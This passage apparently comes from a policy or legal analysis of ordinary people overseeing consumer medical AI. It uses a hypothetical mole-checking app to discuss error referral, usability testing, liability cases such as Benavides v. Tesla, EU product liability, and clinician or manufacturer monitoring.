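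An invented example shows how much each condition matters. Suppose an app would normally label 10,000 moles "harmless", but ten of them are melanomas. It instead refers the 1,000 moles it is least certain about to a doctor, including six of the melanomas. If everyone goes and the doctors make no mistakes, they find all six, with about 166 needless visits for each melanoma found. If only 57% went, the share of surveyed Apple Heart Study participants who contacted an outside provider, doctors would find three or four. In both cases, the app would still label the other four melanomas "harmless" because it was confidently wrong about them.

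There is little direct evidence on whether lay people follow such referrals from an AI. Denecke and Gabarron asked participants whether they would seek a second opinion after each chatbot answer. Depending on the answer, 50% to 89% said they would when it included a disclaimer, and 41% to 88% when it did not. The answers also differed in other ways, so these ranges do not isolate the effect of a disclaimer. Participants also reported intentions, not actual visits. Denecke and Gabarron recommend automatic escalation for dangerous symptoms but did not test it.

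### What usability tests measure

Manufacturers of medical devices already test their products with lay people. The international standard IEC 62366-1 sets out the process. The manufacturer describes who will use the device and where, and identifies mistakes that could cause harm. It tries out early designs with users and improves them. Finally, it watches representative users carry out the tasks in which a mistake could be dangerous, which for the mole app would include taking a sharp photograph. If someone makes a mistake, the testers ask why, and the manufacturer decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

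Like FDA's tests for heart-rhythm software, these tests can reveal confusing screens but are not designed to measure whether people catch wrong outputs. The standard covers use errors, which do not include unexpected results caused by a malfunction. A manufacturer can therefore treat a wrong label as a problem with the app's accuracy and show participants only correct labels.

The tests are also small. FDA's 2016 guidance recommends at least 15 participants from each distinct group of users. If all 15 succeed at a task, the true success rate could still be as low as about 82%. Fifteen participants may be enough to find a badly placed button, but a manufacturer needs far more to measure how often users catch a melanoma that the AI missed.

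A manufacturer claiming that lay oversight is effective would have to show that users reject wrong outputs much more often than right ones and then do something useful about them. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) uses a definition of appropriate reliance that includes both telling correct advice from incorrect advice and acting on the difference. By this definition, someone who accepts every output of a very accurate system is only complying with it, even though they will usually be right. Blanchard and colleagues add that researchers should record separately whether people doubted an answer, tried to check it, succeeded, and changed their decision. For example, a man might doubt his "harmless" label but never see a doctor, in which case his doubt would not prevent any harm.

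### A test for the mole app

For the mole app, the kind of empirical test that Langer and colleagues describe could involve 200 adults without medical training who resemble the app's buyers in age, skin tone and eyesight. Over four weeks, each participant would receive 20 results on their own phone. Each result would come with a photograph of someone else's mole and a short history that mentions any bleeding or change. A biopsy or long follow-up would already have established what each mole was. Fourteen results would be correct "harmless" labels, one would be a melanoma deliberately labelled "harmless", and five would be "suspicious" labels, some of them wrong. After each result, participants would decide whether to book an appointment, and each booking would slightly reduce their payment.

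Researchers often ask people for their own judgment before showing them the AI's advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) explains that this order lets researchers see whether someone abandoned a right answer for wrong advice or kept a wrong answer despite right advice. In this test, participants should see the label first, as they would at home, because asking for their judgment beforehand could make them more careful.

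The manufacturer would publish the pass mark before the test. If one in 1,000 "harmless" labels is given to a melanoma, and catching that melanoma justifies 100 needless visits, users must again be about ten times as likely to override a wrong "harmless" label as a right one. A suitable pass mark would require the test to show, with statistical confidence, that users book an appointment for at least 50% of the melanomas labelled "harmless" and at most 5% of the harmless moles with that label. If the true detection rate were 60%, a test with 200 people would have an almost 90% chance of showing that the rate was above 50%.

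The table applies this pass mark to 10,000 "harmless" labels, ten of them wrong, and compares it with two other cases.

| Users' performance | Melanomas caught | Needless visits | Needless visits per melanoma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass mark (50% and 5%) | 5 | 500 | 100 |
| Rates from Denecke and Gabarron's survey (58% and 14%) | 5.8 | 1,399 | 241 |
| No ability to tell labels apart (5% and 5%) | 0.5 | 500 | 999 |

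Users who did as well as the people in that survey would catch enough melanomas but would still fail because they would make too many needless visits. The survey was about written advice rather than moles, so actual users might do better or worse.

The test would probably overstate how well the app's users catch errors. One "harmless" label in 15 would be wrong, compared with one in 1,000 in the example, and people tend to notice errors more easily when they are common. Participants would also know they were in a study. A manufacturer that failed the test could therefore hardly claim that its customers would do better at home.

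A second group should use a version of the app that advises a visit for any mole that has bled or changed, and should follow that advice. If this group catches as many melanomas as the first with no more needless visits, the first group's judgment has added nothing, and the manufacturer should build the rule into the app. The manufacturer should also repeat the test after any update that changes which moles the app gets wrong, and with people who have used the app for months, since Bo and colleagues warn that users may learn to ignore a disclaimer they see every time. An app that fails the test might still be accurate enough to sell, but its manufacturer should not count users' vigilance as a safeguard against missed melanomas.

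## Who is held responsible when a lay overseer misses an error

If the mole app labels a melanoma harmless and the man does not see a doctor, its manufacturer can argue that the instructions told him to see one if in doubt and that the final decision was his. No court seems to have ruled on this defence for a consumer health app, but courts have heard similar arguments about partly automated cars and legal filings that ordinary people wrote with AI.

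### The moral crumple zone

In a crash, a car's crumple zone collapses to protect the people inside. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) applies the term to a person who had limited control over an automated system but takes the blame when it fails, which protects the technology.

One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot handed control to the pilots, and they put the plane into a recoverable stall. American news reports focused on the pilots' mistakes. But two of the three had mostly flown aircraft that pilots monitor more than they steer, and the controls did not show either pilot what the other was doing. The stall warning stopped at the steepest angles and sounded again whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do. Airbus had begun to replace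 that type of sensor, but this plane still had the old ones.

Elish traces the blame partly to how regulators certify autopilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so if an accident follows, only the pilot can be at fault. The mole app's manufacturer could argue the same about a user it had told to see a doctor.

Operators are not always blamed for a machine's errors. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, gave massive overdoses in six known accidents. Its screen indicated that it had not delivered a dose when it had, so technicians repeated the treatment. The press and the courts focused on the machine and its manufacturer. Elish points out that the technicians could have learned of the fault only from patients who felt pain, and that investigators had already traced the cause by the time the accidents became public.

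The man with the mole resembles those technicians, because a wrong "harmless" label looks exactly like a right one. People may therefore blame him less readily than they blamed the pilots, but he may still blame himself. Elish warns that people who believe they are at fault may not use their legal rights, and a patient who thinks "I should have had it checked" may never speak to a lawyer. Her article addresses public perceptions of blame, not legal liability, though she expects perceptions to influence the law.

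### A duty to check and liability for failing to

A duty to check covers what a person must do before any harm occurs, while liability determines who pays or is punished afterwards. Someone who breaches a duty to check can still share liability with the manufacturer, as the driver in the Tesla case did.

Under EU law, a man who uses an app to check a mole has no duty to oversee the app, because he is not a deployer. A court could still reduce his compensation if he was careless about his own safety. Lawyers call this contributory or comparative fault, and it does not require him to have owed a duty to anyone. Whether a reasonable person in his position would have acted differently therefore matters more in court than whether he is called an overseer.

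Solaiman and Malik raise the possibility that patients obliged to act on an AI's recommendations could be held responsible for harm if they do not. Under such a rule, a manufacturer could blame the mole app's user both for ignoring a correct "suspicious" label and for trusting a wrong "harmless" one.

### Drivers who supervise a partly automated car

Cars provide the fullest legal record of ordinary people supervising automation. In Level 2 automation, the car can steer, brake and accelerate while the driver supervises.

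*UN Regulation No 171* (2024), from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe, sets international rules for approving driver-assistance systems. It applies in the EU but not in the United States. Under these rules, the driver "always" remains responsible for controlling the vehicle and must permanently monitor the surroundings and the system. But the regulation is addressed to manufacturers, and drivers' legal duties come from national traffic law.

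Its introduction acknowledges that the better a system is, the more a driver will trust it and the less closely they will supervise it over time. Some drivers may even mistake it for full self-driving. Manufacturers therefore have to build in a check that the driver's hands are on the wheel, their eyes are on the road, or both. If the driver looks away for too long, the car must warn them, and if they don't respond, it must stop. UNECE concedes that this monitoring cannot directly detect a driver who is looking at the road while thinking about something else, and that no regulation can guarantee that drivers read and understand the manufacturer's information.

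GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists a proposed rule change from April under which systems would no longer have to ask drivers to hold the wheel on motorway-like roads at up to 130 km/h. Drivers would have less to do but would still have to supervise.

Britain takes a different approach to self-driving cars. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* defines a "user-in-charge" as a person who, while an authorised self-driving feature is engaged, is in a position to control the car but is not controlling it. This person commits no offence through the way the car drives, so they are not guilty if it runs a red light.

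If the car signals the person to take over, the immunity ends when the time allowed for doing so runs out. The immunity does not cover unpaid tolls, a car that the person has parked illegally and left, or use of the feature in the wrong place after deliberate tampering. It also does not cover the person's own condition, so a drunk user-in-charge can still be prosecuted. Anyone who relies on the immunity in court must prove that they were the user-in-charge and, in most cases, that the time to take over had not run out.

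An earlier statute, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, covers compensation for victims. If an insured automated car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays, and the person in the driving seat can claim too. But the insurer owes that person nothing if the accident was wholly due to their negligence in letting the car drive itself when this was inappropriate.

The 2024 Act's immunity is not yet in operation. The law firm CMS expects full implementation in the second half of 2027 (*UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*). Rules against marketing driver assistance as self-driving will start earlier, on 7 January 2027 (Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime*). The distinction matters because a driver who has only assistance gets no immunity.

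British law does not blame people for errors they were not expected to watch for, but they become responsible again once they receive a clear request they can understand. A "suspicious" label with advice to see a doctor within four weeks resembles such a request, while a "harmless" label gives the user nothing to act on.

### *Benavides v. Tesla*

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S near his home in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot system engaged. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing nearby. Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was severely injured.

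The evidence against McGee was strong. According to the *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025), he accepted that Autopilot did not make the car self-driving and that it was his job to react to stop signs. The car displayed a reminder to keep his hands on the wheel each time he engaged the steering function. He had also pressed the accelerator, overriding the cruise control's 45 mph limit on that road. In three months of ownership, he had received 23 "strikeouts" for inattentive driving. He often responded by pulling over, shifting into park and back into drive, and continuing with Autopilot.

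There was also evidence against Tesla. The owner's manual restricted the steering function to highways and limited-access roads, but the car let drivers use it on country roads like this one. Tesla had recorded McGee's repeated inattention without significantly restricting his use of the system. Before the crash the car detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it gave no audible alert and did not brake. The two sides disputed whether McGee's foot on the accelerator had disabled the automatic braking.

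Tesla asked the judge, Beth Bloom, to rule before trial that McGee was the sole cause, but she refused. McGee had admitted his duty to drive safely, but he had also testified that he expected Autopilot to avoid the collision, and an injury can have more than one substantial cause. The plaintiffs' experts had given evidence that Autopilot's design made drivers complacent, and that General Motors already prevented drivers from using a similar system on unsuitable roads. The claim about inadequate warnings also went to trial, partly because drivers might struggle to learn the risks from a manual on the car's touchscreen, Stempel (2025) reports in *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash*.

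In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. McGee was not a defendant because he had already settled with the plaintiffs, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). The jury set compensatory damages at about $129 million, of which Tesla owed about $43 million. It also ordered Tesla alone to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter.

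Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. Business groups argue in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit* (2026) that no car sold in 2019 would have prevented the crash and that a company need not warn people about a risk as obvious as distracted driving. They add that such verdicts will discourage manufacturers from offering new safety features. Florida, Alabama and Georgia also support Tesla. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that, if the finding of liability stands, the states want punitive damages limited to three times Tesla's compensatory share. That would reduce the total from about $243 million to about $170 million.

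The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), lists the appeal as pending, with a last entry on 9 July, and no decision seems to have appeared by early December. Even if the verdict is upheld, other juries may decide differently. In the first trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot, the driver had been drinking and the jury cleared Tesla, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects Following 70-Page Summary Judgment*.

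Judge Bloom's pretrial ruling matters more for lay overseers generally than the size of the award. McGee had a clear duty to supervise, knew about it and admitted neglecting it, but Tesla still had to defend at trial a design that allegedly made the neglect more likely.

### Why a patient's position differs from a driver's

McGee could have prevented the crash just by looking up. He acknowledged that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, about 11 seconds of travel at 62 mph. He had the knowledge he needed, because any licensed driver understands a stop sign, but he was not paying attention.

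The man with the mole could look at it every day for weeks and still not see that the label is wrong. An alarm that brings a driver's eyes back to the road, or a reminder to stay alert, would not help him. It should therefore be harder to show that he was at fault for trusting the label than that McGee was at fault for looking away.

His claim is also stronger because the app's maker would struggle to call his reliance on the app misuse. Tesla could point out that it had told drivers not to depend on Autopilot, but a company that sells a mole app to people who cannot judge moles expects them to rely on its labels, at least in deciding whether to see a doctor.

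But the patient is in a worse position than the people who sued Tesla because he is both the overseer and the victim. Benavides Leon and Angulo were not at fault, so they could still recover Tesla's share of the damages despite McGee's fault. Marquette University Law School notes that most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the drivers themselves, and that in most states a driver who was 67% at fault would collect nothing. Suppose a patient loses $300,000 and a jury finds him 60% at fault. In a state that only subtracts his share, he receives $120,000. In most states he receives nothing because he was more than half at fault. A few states traditionally bar a negligence claim if the injured person was at fault at all, though their rules for defective products can differ.

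### People who represent themselves in court

People without lawyers increasingly use chatbots to write their court documents, and the chatbots sometimes invent cases. These users are lay overseers of output that a judge is certain to examine. In 2026, a public database kept by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin passed 1,000 decisions involving invented material, and people representing themselves account for more than half of them.

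Courts generally hold litigants who represent themselves responsible for what they file, but treat them more leniently than lawyers. In US federal courts, Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure applies to both. Anyone who signs a filing certifies that its legal arguments have a proper basis, to the best of their knowledge after a reasonable inquiry. What counts as reasonable depends on the circumstances, so a judge can take a lack of legal training into account.

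The consequences in 2025 ranged from a warning to a substantial fine. In *Sanders v. United States*, the Court of Federal Claims warned a self-represented plaintiff about citing nonexistent cases but imposed no penalty. In *Ferris v. Amazon*, a federal judge in Mississippi ordered the plaintiff to pay the costs that the invented cases had caused Amazon. In *Specter Aviation v. Laprade*, a Quebec court fined a 74-year-old man 5,000 Canadian dollars. The judge sympathised with the difficulty of defending himself without a lawyer but held that he still had to check what he filed.

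In June 2025, the High Court in London considered *Al-Haroun v Qatar National Bank*, in which a solicitor had used legal research his client had done with AI, without checking it. Of 45 citations, 18 were to cases that did not exist. The client apologised and accepted responsibility, but the court directed its criticism at the solicitor and found it extraordinary that a lawyer had relied on a client for the accuracy of legal research. The judges evidently did not regard a lay person's check as a substitute for a professional's.

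In March 2026, the insurer Nippon Life sued OpenAI in Chicago, seeking to move responsibility to the company behind the chatbot. It alleges that ChatGPT in effect practised law without a licence by helping a woman reopen a settled dispute with a stream of filings. This is only an allegation, and a ruling for the insurer would depart considerably from the usual practice of holding the person who signs responsible.

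It is reasonable to expect more of these litigants than of a patient because they can look up a case. Anyone can search for one by name in free databases, which cover many courts' decisions. If nothing appears, the litigant can ask a court clerk or a law librarian, or leave the case out. The search takes a few minutes, requires no legal training and is not subject to the chatbot's errors. A layperson can therefore check a citation more easily than a label on a mole, much as they can check a doubtful glucose reading.

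A chatbot may also cite a real case and misstate what the court decided. To notice that, the litigant has to read the judgment and understand which parts of it are binding, which can be difficult even for a law student. Checking that a case exists is easy, so it would be harsher to fine a litigant for misunderstanding a real case than for citing an invented one.

### European product liability from 9 December 2026

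A patient in the EU can claim compensation for a defective product without proving that the manufacturer was careless. The Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, sets new rules for such claims. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it covers products placed on the market or put into service after that date. The 1985 directive still covers older products. The Commission also proposed a separate directive on AI liability but withdrew it in 2025.

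The new directive expressly treats software as a product, so it covers the mole app whether the man downloads it or uses it online. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that a person may expect or that the law requires. Courts consider the product's instructions, its reasonably foreseeable use and the needs of its intended users. They also consider whether a product meant to prevent harm has failed to do so. According to the directive's preamble, warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, so a screen that tells users to consult a doctor would not by itself excuse a dangerously inaccurate app.

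Under Article 13, the fault of the injured person can reduce or remove the manufacturer's liability. The preamble's example is someone who negligently fails to install an update that would have prevented the harm. A lay person can install an update, so the example is little help in deciding whether they are at fault for missing an error in an output they cannot judge. Article 13 leaves national courts to decide what counts as fault and how much it affects liability.

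Under the same article, the manufacturer remains fully liable to the injured person when the harm results from both a defect and something a third party did. Suppose the man does show the mole to a family doctor, who glances at the app's "harmless" label and sends him home. If the app is defective, its manufacturer could not reduce the man's compensation by blaming the doctor, though it might be able to recover part of the money from the doctor later.

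The claimant still has to prove the defect, the harm and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and if the manufacturer does not comply, the court must presume that the product was defective. This could matter to a home user, who has no access to the app's test results or records. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely.

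Courts also presume a product defective if it breaches mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. The dispute over Article 14 of the AI Act could therefore affect compensation. Once the Act's high-risk rules apply to medical devices in August 2028, a patient could argue that the court should presume the app defective because it did not let its user oversee it effectively. The manufacturer could answer that Article 14 never made the patient an overseer, or that the app's design was "appropriate and proportionate". Even if the court applies the presumption, the manufacturer can rebut it with evidence.

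Health chatbots raise a further difficulty because the preamble excludes mere information from the definition of a product. In *VI v Krone-Verlag* (2021), the EU's Court of Justice considered a newspaper column that recommended leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours. The columnist had meant minutes, and a reader who followed the advice injured her foot. The court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A chatbot company could compare its answers to that column. A patient could reply that the software generates the advice, so a dangerous answer shows a fault in the software. The mole app's label is easier to treat as part of how the product works, because the app's purpose is to classify photographs.

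### Direct sales and the learned-intermediary doctrine

In the United States, a manufacturer normally has to warn users about its product's risks. Most states make an exception for prescription drugs and devices. Under the learned-intermediary doctrine, the manufacturer can fulfil this duty by adequately warning the doctor, who knows the patient, weighs the risks and passes on what the patient needs to know.

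Some courts have asked whether the doctrine still makes sense when companies market directly to patients. In *Perez v. Wyeth* (1999), a case about a contraceptive implant advertised to women, New Jersey's highest court held that a manufacturer that advertises directly to consumers may also have to warn them directly. The Texas Supreme Court declined to adopt such an exception in *Centocor v. Hamilton* (2012), where a patient had watched the manufacturer's video about her treatment. In both cases a doctor had prescribed the product.

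Nobody prescribes an app that a patient buys for himself, so the reason for the learned intermediary doctrine disappears. The manufacturer has to warn the patient in words he can understand. The patient can't be his own learned intermediary. Advising him to consult a doctor doesn't make that doctor an intermediary either, because the doctor did not choose the app and may never have heard of it.

Cases between a prescription and a direct sale are harder. A dermatologist might recommend the app to a patient, or a company might arrange an online prescription after a short questionnaire. A court would have to decide whether the professional had exercised enough judgment for the manufacturer to rely on them to warn the patient. The American Law Institute's influential 1998 restatement of US product liability law requires a manufacturer to warn patients directly when it knows or has reason to know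 that health professionals will not be in a position to reduce the risk. That principle would favour the patient if the professional's involvement was only a formality.

A clear, direct warning may defeat a claim that the manufacturer failed to warn. It would not necessarily defeat a claim that the app's design was defective, since a warning does not always excuse a company from removing a danger. In *Benavides*, the jury heard both kinds of claim.

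Federal law may block some of these claims before a jury hears them. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that FDA's premarket approval of a device prevents most state-law claims that challenge its safety or labelling. Under *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), federal law usually does not block such claims when FDA cleared the device as substantially equivalent to an existing one. The law is less clear for a new type of device that FDA places in Class II with special controls. Apple took this route for its pulse check, and it is a plausible one for the mole app.

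### Terms that tell users to check

Chatbot companies also try to use contracts to make users responsible for checking outputs. OpenAI, for example, requires users to evaluate outputs at their own risk. In its consumer terms as of 2025, Anthropic similarly told users not to rely on outputs without independently confirming their accuracy. Users can follow this instruction more easily when they ask for the date of a battle than when they ask about a mole, because most cannot independently confirm a diagnosis without seeing a doctor.

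A term like this can serve as a warning, an attempt to exclude liability, or both. As a warning, it can help the company. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that a radio host was accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court dismissed the host's defamation claim, partly because OpenAI had warned users about errors and a reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the output as fact. Unlike a patient, the journalist also had a link to a document that could be checked, the real legal complaint, and soon established that the story was untrue.

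In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had wrongly told a grieving passenger that he could apply for a reduced fare after his flight. Air Canada argued that he could have found the correct rule on another page of its website. A Canadian tribunal saw no reason why he should have to check one part of the site against another, and awarded him about 800 Canadian dollars. The ruling suggests that a company cannot always defend a confident wrong answer by showing that the customer could easily have found the right one.

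These terms are weak exclusions of liability in Europe. The new Product Liability Directive does not allow a manufacturer to limit or exclude its liability to an injured person by contract. Under EU law on unfair terms, a clause that excludes liability for a consumer's death or injury may also be unfair, and UK law prevents a business from excluding liability to consumers for death or injury caused by its negligence. This may be one reason OpenAI has separate terms for European users.

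American law varies by state, but nearly every state has adopted the Uniform Commercial Code for sales of goods. Under the Code, courts presume that limiting damages for personal injuries from consumer goods is unconscionable. But an online chatbot may not count as goods, and it is also uncertain whether it counts as a product under product liability law. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over a teenager's death to proceed insofar as they concerned the design of a chatbot app rather than the ideas expressed in it. The parties later agreed to settle, so no appeals court will rule on the question in that case.

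### Who would pay for the missed melanoma

Suppose a man in the EU downloads the mole app in January 2027. It labels his mole harmless, and four months later a dermatologist finds a melanoma that has spread. He sues the manufacturer under the national law that implements the new directive.

If the manufacturer released the app in 2025, the parties might first dispute whether that law applies. The man could argue that each download puts a new copy on the market, or that updates since December 2026 have changed the app substantially. Rules written for physical products do not give a clear answer.

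He then has to show that the app was defective. One missed melanoma does not prove this, because every test for cancer misses some cases. If the manufacturer truthfully stated that the app finds 95 of every 100 melanomas, it can argue that users should expect some misses. He can answer that a person who reads "harmless" expects to be safe, whatever accuracy figure appears elsewhere in the app. His case would be much stronger if he could show a pattern, for example that the app often missed melanomas with little pigment and that the manufacturer knew. Disclosure of the company's test results could settle that.

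Harm is also hard to prove. The app did not cause the cancer, so he has to show that he would have seen a doctor if the label had been right or if he had never used the app, and that earlier treatment would have helped. Often a delay only lowers the chance of a cure. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), a doctor's mistake delayed a patient's cancer treatment by nine months and reduced his chance of a cure from 42% to 25%. England's highest court refused compensation for the lost chance because he would probably not have been cured even without the delay. French courts are more willing to compensate for lost chances, so the outcome may depend on where the man with the mole lives.

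His own conduct would matter only then. Courts have not yet applied the fault rule to an app like this, but some outcomes are easier to predict than others.

| What happened | Probable effect on his claim |
|---|---|
| The label was "harmless" and he had no symptoms | Little basis for a reduction |
| The label was "harmless", but the mole bled for weeks and the app had clearly advised a visit for any bleeding | A reduction is likely, and a court could reject the claim |
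| He ignored a warning that the photograph was blurred | A reduction is possible if the blur caused the error |
| The label was "suspicious" and he did not see a doctor | The claim probably fails because the app was right |

Bleeding makes the second situation hard to decide. A lay person can notice it and follow a simple instruction about it, so it seems fair to expect that of him. But he may have thought the bleeding was harmless because of the app's "harmless" label. Judge Bloom accepted similar reasoning when she allowed a jury to consider whether Autopilot had encouraged the inattention for which Tesla blamed McGee. A court could likewise find that the user was partly at fault and that the app contributed to his mistake.

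In the United States, the same man would also have to show that federal law did not block his claim, and in most states he would recover nothing if a jury found him mostly at fault. A manufacturer there has a strong incentive to fill its app with advice to see a doctor, because it can show the jury any advice the man disregarded.

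## Giving the oversight to someone other than the user

If the man with the mole cannot tell whether the label is right, someone else could check it for him. The main candidates differ in what they can see, what they cost and how they fail.

| Who checks | What they can see | Main cost | How the check fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clinician, before any result goes out | The photograph and the user's answers | Clinicians' time, and a delay for the user | The clinician approves too readily |
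| A clinician, for flagged results only | The same, for a small share of users | Much less of that time | Confident errors never reach the clinician |
| A hospital, pharmacy or insurer | Its own records on the patient | Staff, and some of the patient's privacy | It has too few cases, or a reason not to look |
| The manufacturer, with a regulator as auditor | Patterns across all users | Finding out what happened to users | The pattern emerges after the harm |
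| A professional who is the only permitted user | The patient in person | An appointment for every check | People who can't get an appointment go without |

### A clinician who reviews every result

A dermatologist working for the manufacturer could review every photograph before the app shows a label. In the Dutch smartwatch trial, nurses similarly read each ECG within 24 hours. The dermatologist has training that the user lacks, but sees only the photographs the user sends. If a photograph is blurred, the dermatologist may make the same mistake as the app.

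The main obstacle is cost. Suppose again that 10,000 "harmless" labels include ten melanomas, and that a dermatologist needs one minute per photograph. Reviewing all the photographs would take about 167 hours, or nearly 17 hours for each melanoma found, even if the dermatologist missed none. The manufacturer would in effect be running a remote dermatology clinic and would have to charge accordingly.

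A reviewer with that workload may also stop looking closely. Utah officials tried to rule this out in a draft law of 24 November 2026 (Nonalgorithmic, *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement*, 2026). "Meaningful review" would require a licensed provider to evaluate "the specific output for the specific individual" before it reaches the patient, with authority to change or reject it. Checking a sample of outputs, checking them after release, or confirming only that the system ran would not count. The draft also excludes arrangements in which an output goes ahead unless the clinician stops it, and reviews by clinicians who have too many outputs, too little time or too little information. *Beyond Automation* (Tambone, Campanozzi and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that oversight requires competence and independence, not just the formal presence of a human.

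Professionals show automation bias too. In the 2026 study, physicians answering medical questions with a language model gave up a right answer about 35% of the time when the model was wrong.

Fear of lawsuits may add to the pressure to agree. Nonalgorithmic reports an experiment at Brown University in which 652 adults read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. When the case involved no AI, 56.3% sided with the patient, compared with 72.9% when an AI had flagged the bleed. A clinician who expects jurors to react this way has a reason to go along with a flag that looks wrong. In a second study, about 75% sided against the radiologist who read the scan only after the AI had flagged it, compared with 53% when the radiologist had also read it beforehand. Reading the scan first may therefore protect the reviewer in court, and it keeps their first judgment independent of the AI.

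### A clinician who reviews only flagged cases

Reviewing fewer cases costs less, but the benefit depends on which cases the software flags. SkinVision's dermatologists look at pictures the software flags as a cancer risk, so they can correct false alarms but not melanomas the software missed.

*The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD* (Shojaei, Yakar and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for prostate scans that also flags uncertainty. If the software has high confidence that a scan shows no significant cancer, its output becomes the final diagnosis. Radiologists read all the other scans, including those the software rates as probably clear. The paper cites an estimate that this kind of sorting reduces radiologists' workload by 12.5%. The reduction is modest, presumably because the software needs very high confidence to clear a scan.

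In the earlier example of automatic referral, a mole app could flag its 1,000 least certain results for a dermatologist, who could review them in about 17 hours. If these included six of the ten melanomas, the review would take less than three hours per melanoma, compared with nearly 17 hours per melanoma for a full review. But the app would still label the other four melanomas "harmless".

Checking a random sample of the unflagged results as well would hardly help those four people. A 5% sample would add 450 photographs and find, on average, 0.2 melanomas. Random samples help estimate how often a system errs, but a manufacturer cannot rely on them to catch a particular error.

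### A hospital, pharmacy or insurer as the deployer

An organisation that accepts a deployer's duties can put a competent person in charge of oversight, and it often knows things about the patient that the manufacturer does not. A hospital has the man's medical history and may later receive his biopsy result. An insurer may receive a claim for cancer treatment months after his mole was labelled "harmless", whichever doctor he went to. A pharmacy knows which other medicines he takes, which helps it check an automated prescription but not assess a mole.

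Utah's draft would require hospitals to answer six questions in writing about every AI tool they run, according to Nonalgorithmic. These include which version is running, when a clinician must review or overrule it, and who learns of a failure. A home user could answer almost none of them. Hospitals need the manufacturer's help to answer some of them, and from 28 December 2026 a US federal rule will no longer require certified health-record systems to disclose how predictive tools were built and how well they perform. The Utah draft would have hospitals obtain that information before they deploy a tool.

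Each of these organisations also has its own interests. An insurer pays for the appointments that a cautious app recommends, so it may prefer an app that reassures people. A patient may not want an insurer to know that he is worried about cancer. An organisation that avoids looking at the results may avoid a deployer's duties altogether.

A single hospital may also have too few cases to notice a problem. If its patients receive 2,000 "harmless" labels a year and one in 1,000 is wrong, it can expect two missed melanomas a year. If there are four the next year, the app could have become worse, but the increase could easily be due to chance.

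### Monitoring across all users

A manufacturer can detect patterns that individual users cannot. Suppose an update doubles the share of "harmless" labels given to melanomas, from one in 1,000 to two in 1,000. Even after the update, a man who receives three "harmless" labels a year would get a wrong one less than once every 160 years on average, so he could not tell that the error rate had changed.

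Suppose the manufacturer issues 100,000 "harmless" labels a month, and the update raises the number of missed melanomas from 100 a month to 200. Even if the company eventually learns of only one in five, the number it knows about rises from 20 a month to 40. Chance alone would rarely push that number above 30, so 40 is good evidence that something is wrong. The company can then look for what the missed cases have in common, such as a particular phone camera or moles with little pigment.

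This evidence comes too late for many of the people affected. If doctors take four months to find the melanomas, the app will have issued another 400,000 "harmless" labels by then, about 800 of them wrong. The company can withdraw the update and ask users to have their moles checked again, which may still help some of them, but it discovers the problem by counting cases that have already gone wrong. A faster signal, such as a sudden rise in the share of "harmless" labels, might appear within days, but the company would still not know which of those labels were wrong.

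Monitoring also depends on learning what happened to users. Shojaei and colleagues write that under EU law, manufacturers have the main responsibility for monitoring devices after sale, but healthcare providers supply the real-world evidence. A home app has no healthcare provider to supply this evidence. Device law, unlike the AI Act, requires manufacturers to report statistically significant increases in non-serious incidents, but a manufacturer that rarely hears about missed melanomas has few incidents to count.

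Yang and colleagues warn that reports triggered by incidents are poorly suited to catching "silent failure", in which a system gradually becomes less useful while appearing to work normally. They want minimum standards for detecting such changes, with separate results for different groups of patients. For the mole app, stable average accuracy could hide a decline on dark skin.

A manufacturer has a commercial reason not to search for its own missed cancers, so a regulator may have to require it to. Examining a random sample of users would be expensive, because doctors would have to see about 1,000 people with "harmless" labels to find one melanoma. Matching users' names with a cancer registry would be cheaper but less private. Utah has tried to limit the loss of privacy in its agreement with Nolla Health, whose AI prescribes acne treatment. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's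 *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) makes the company responsible for monitoring and lets it share patients' data with outside auditors the state has vetted, but only if individual records are de-identified.

### Restricting the product to professionals

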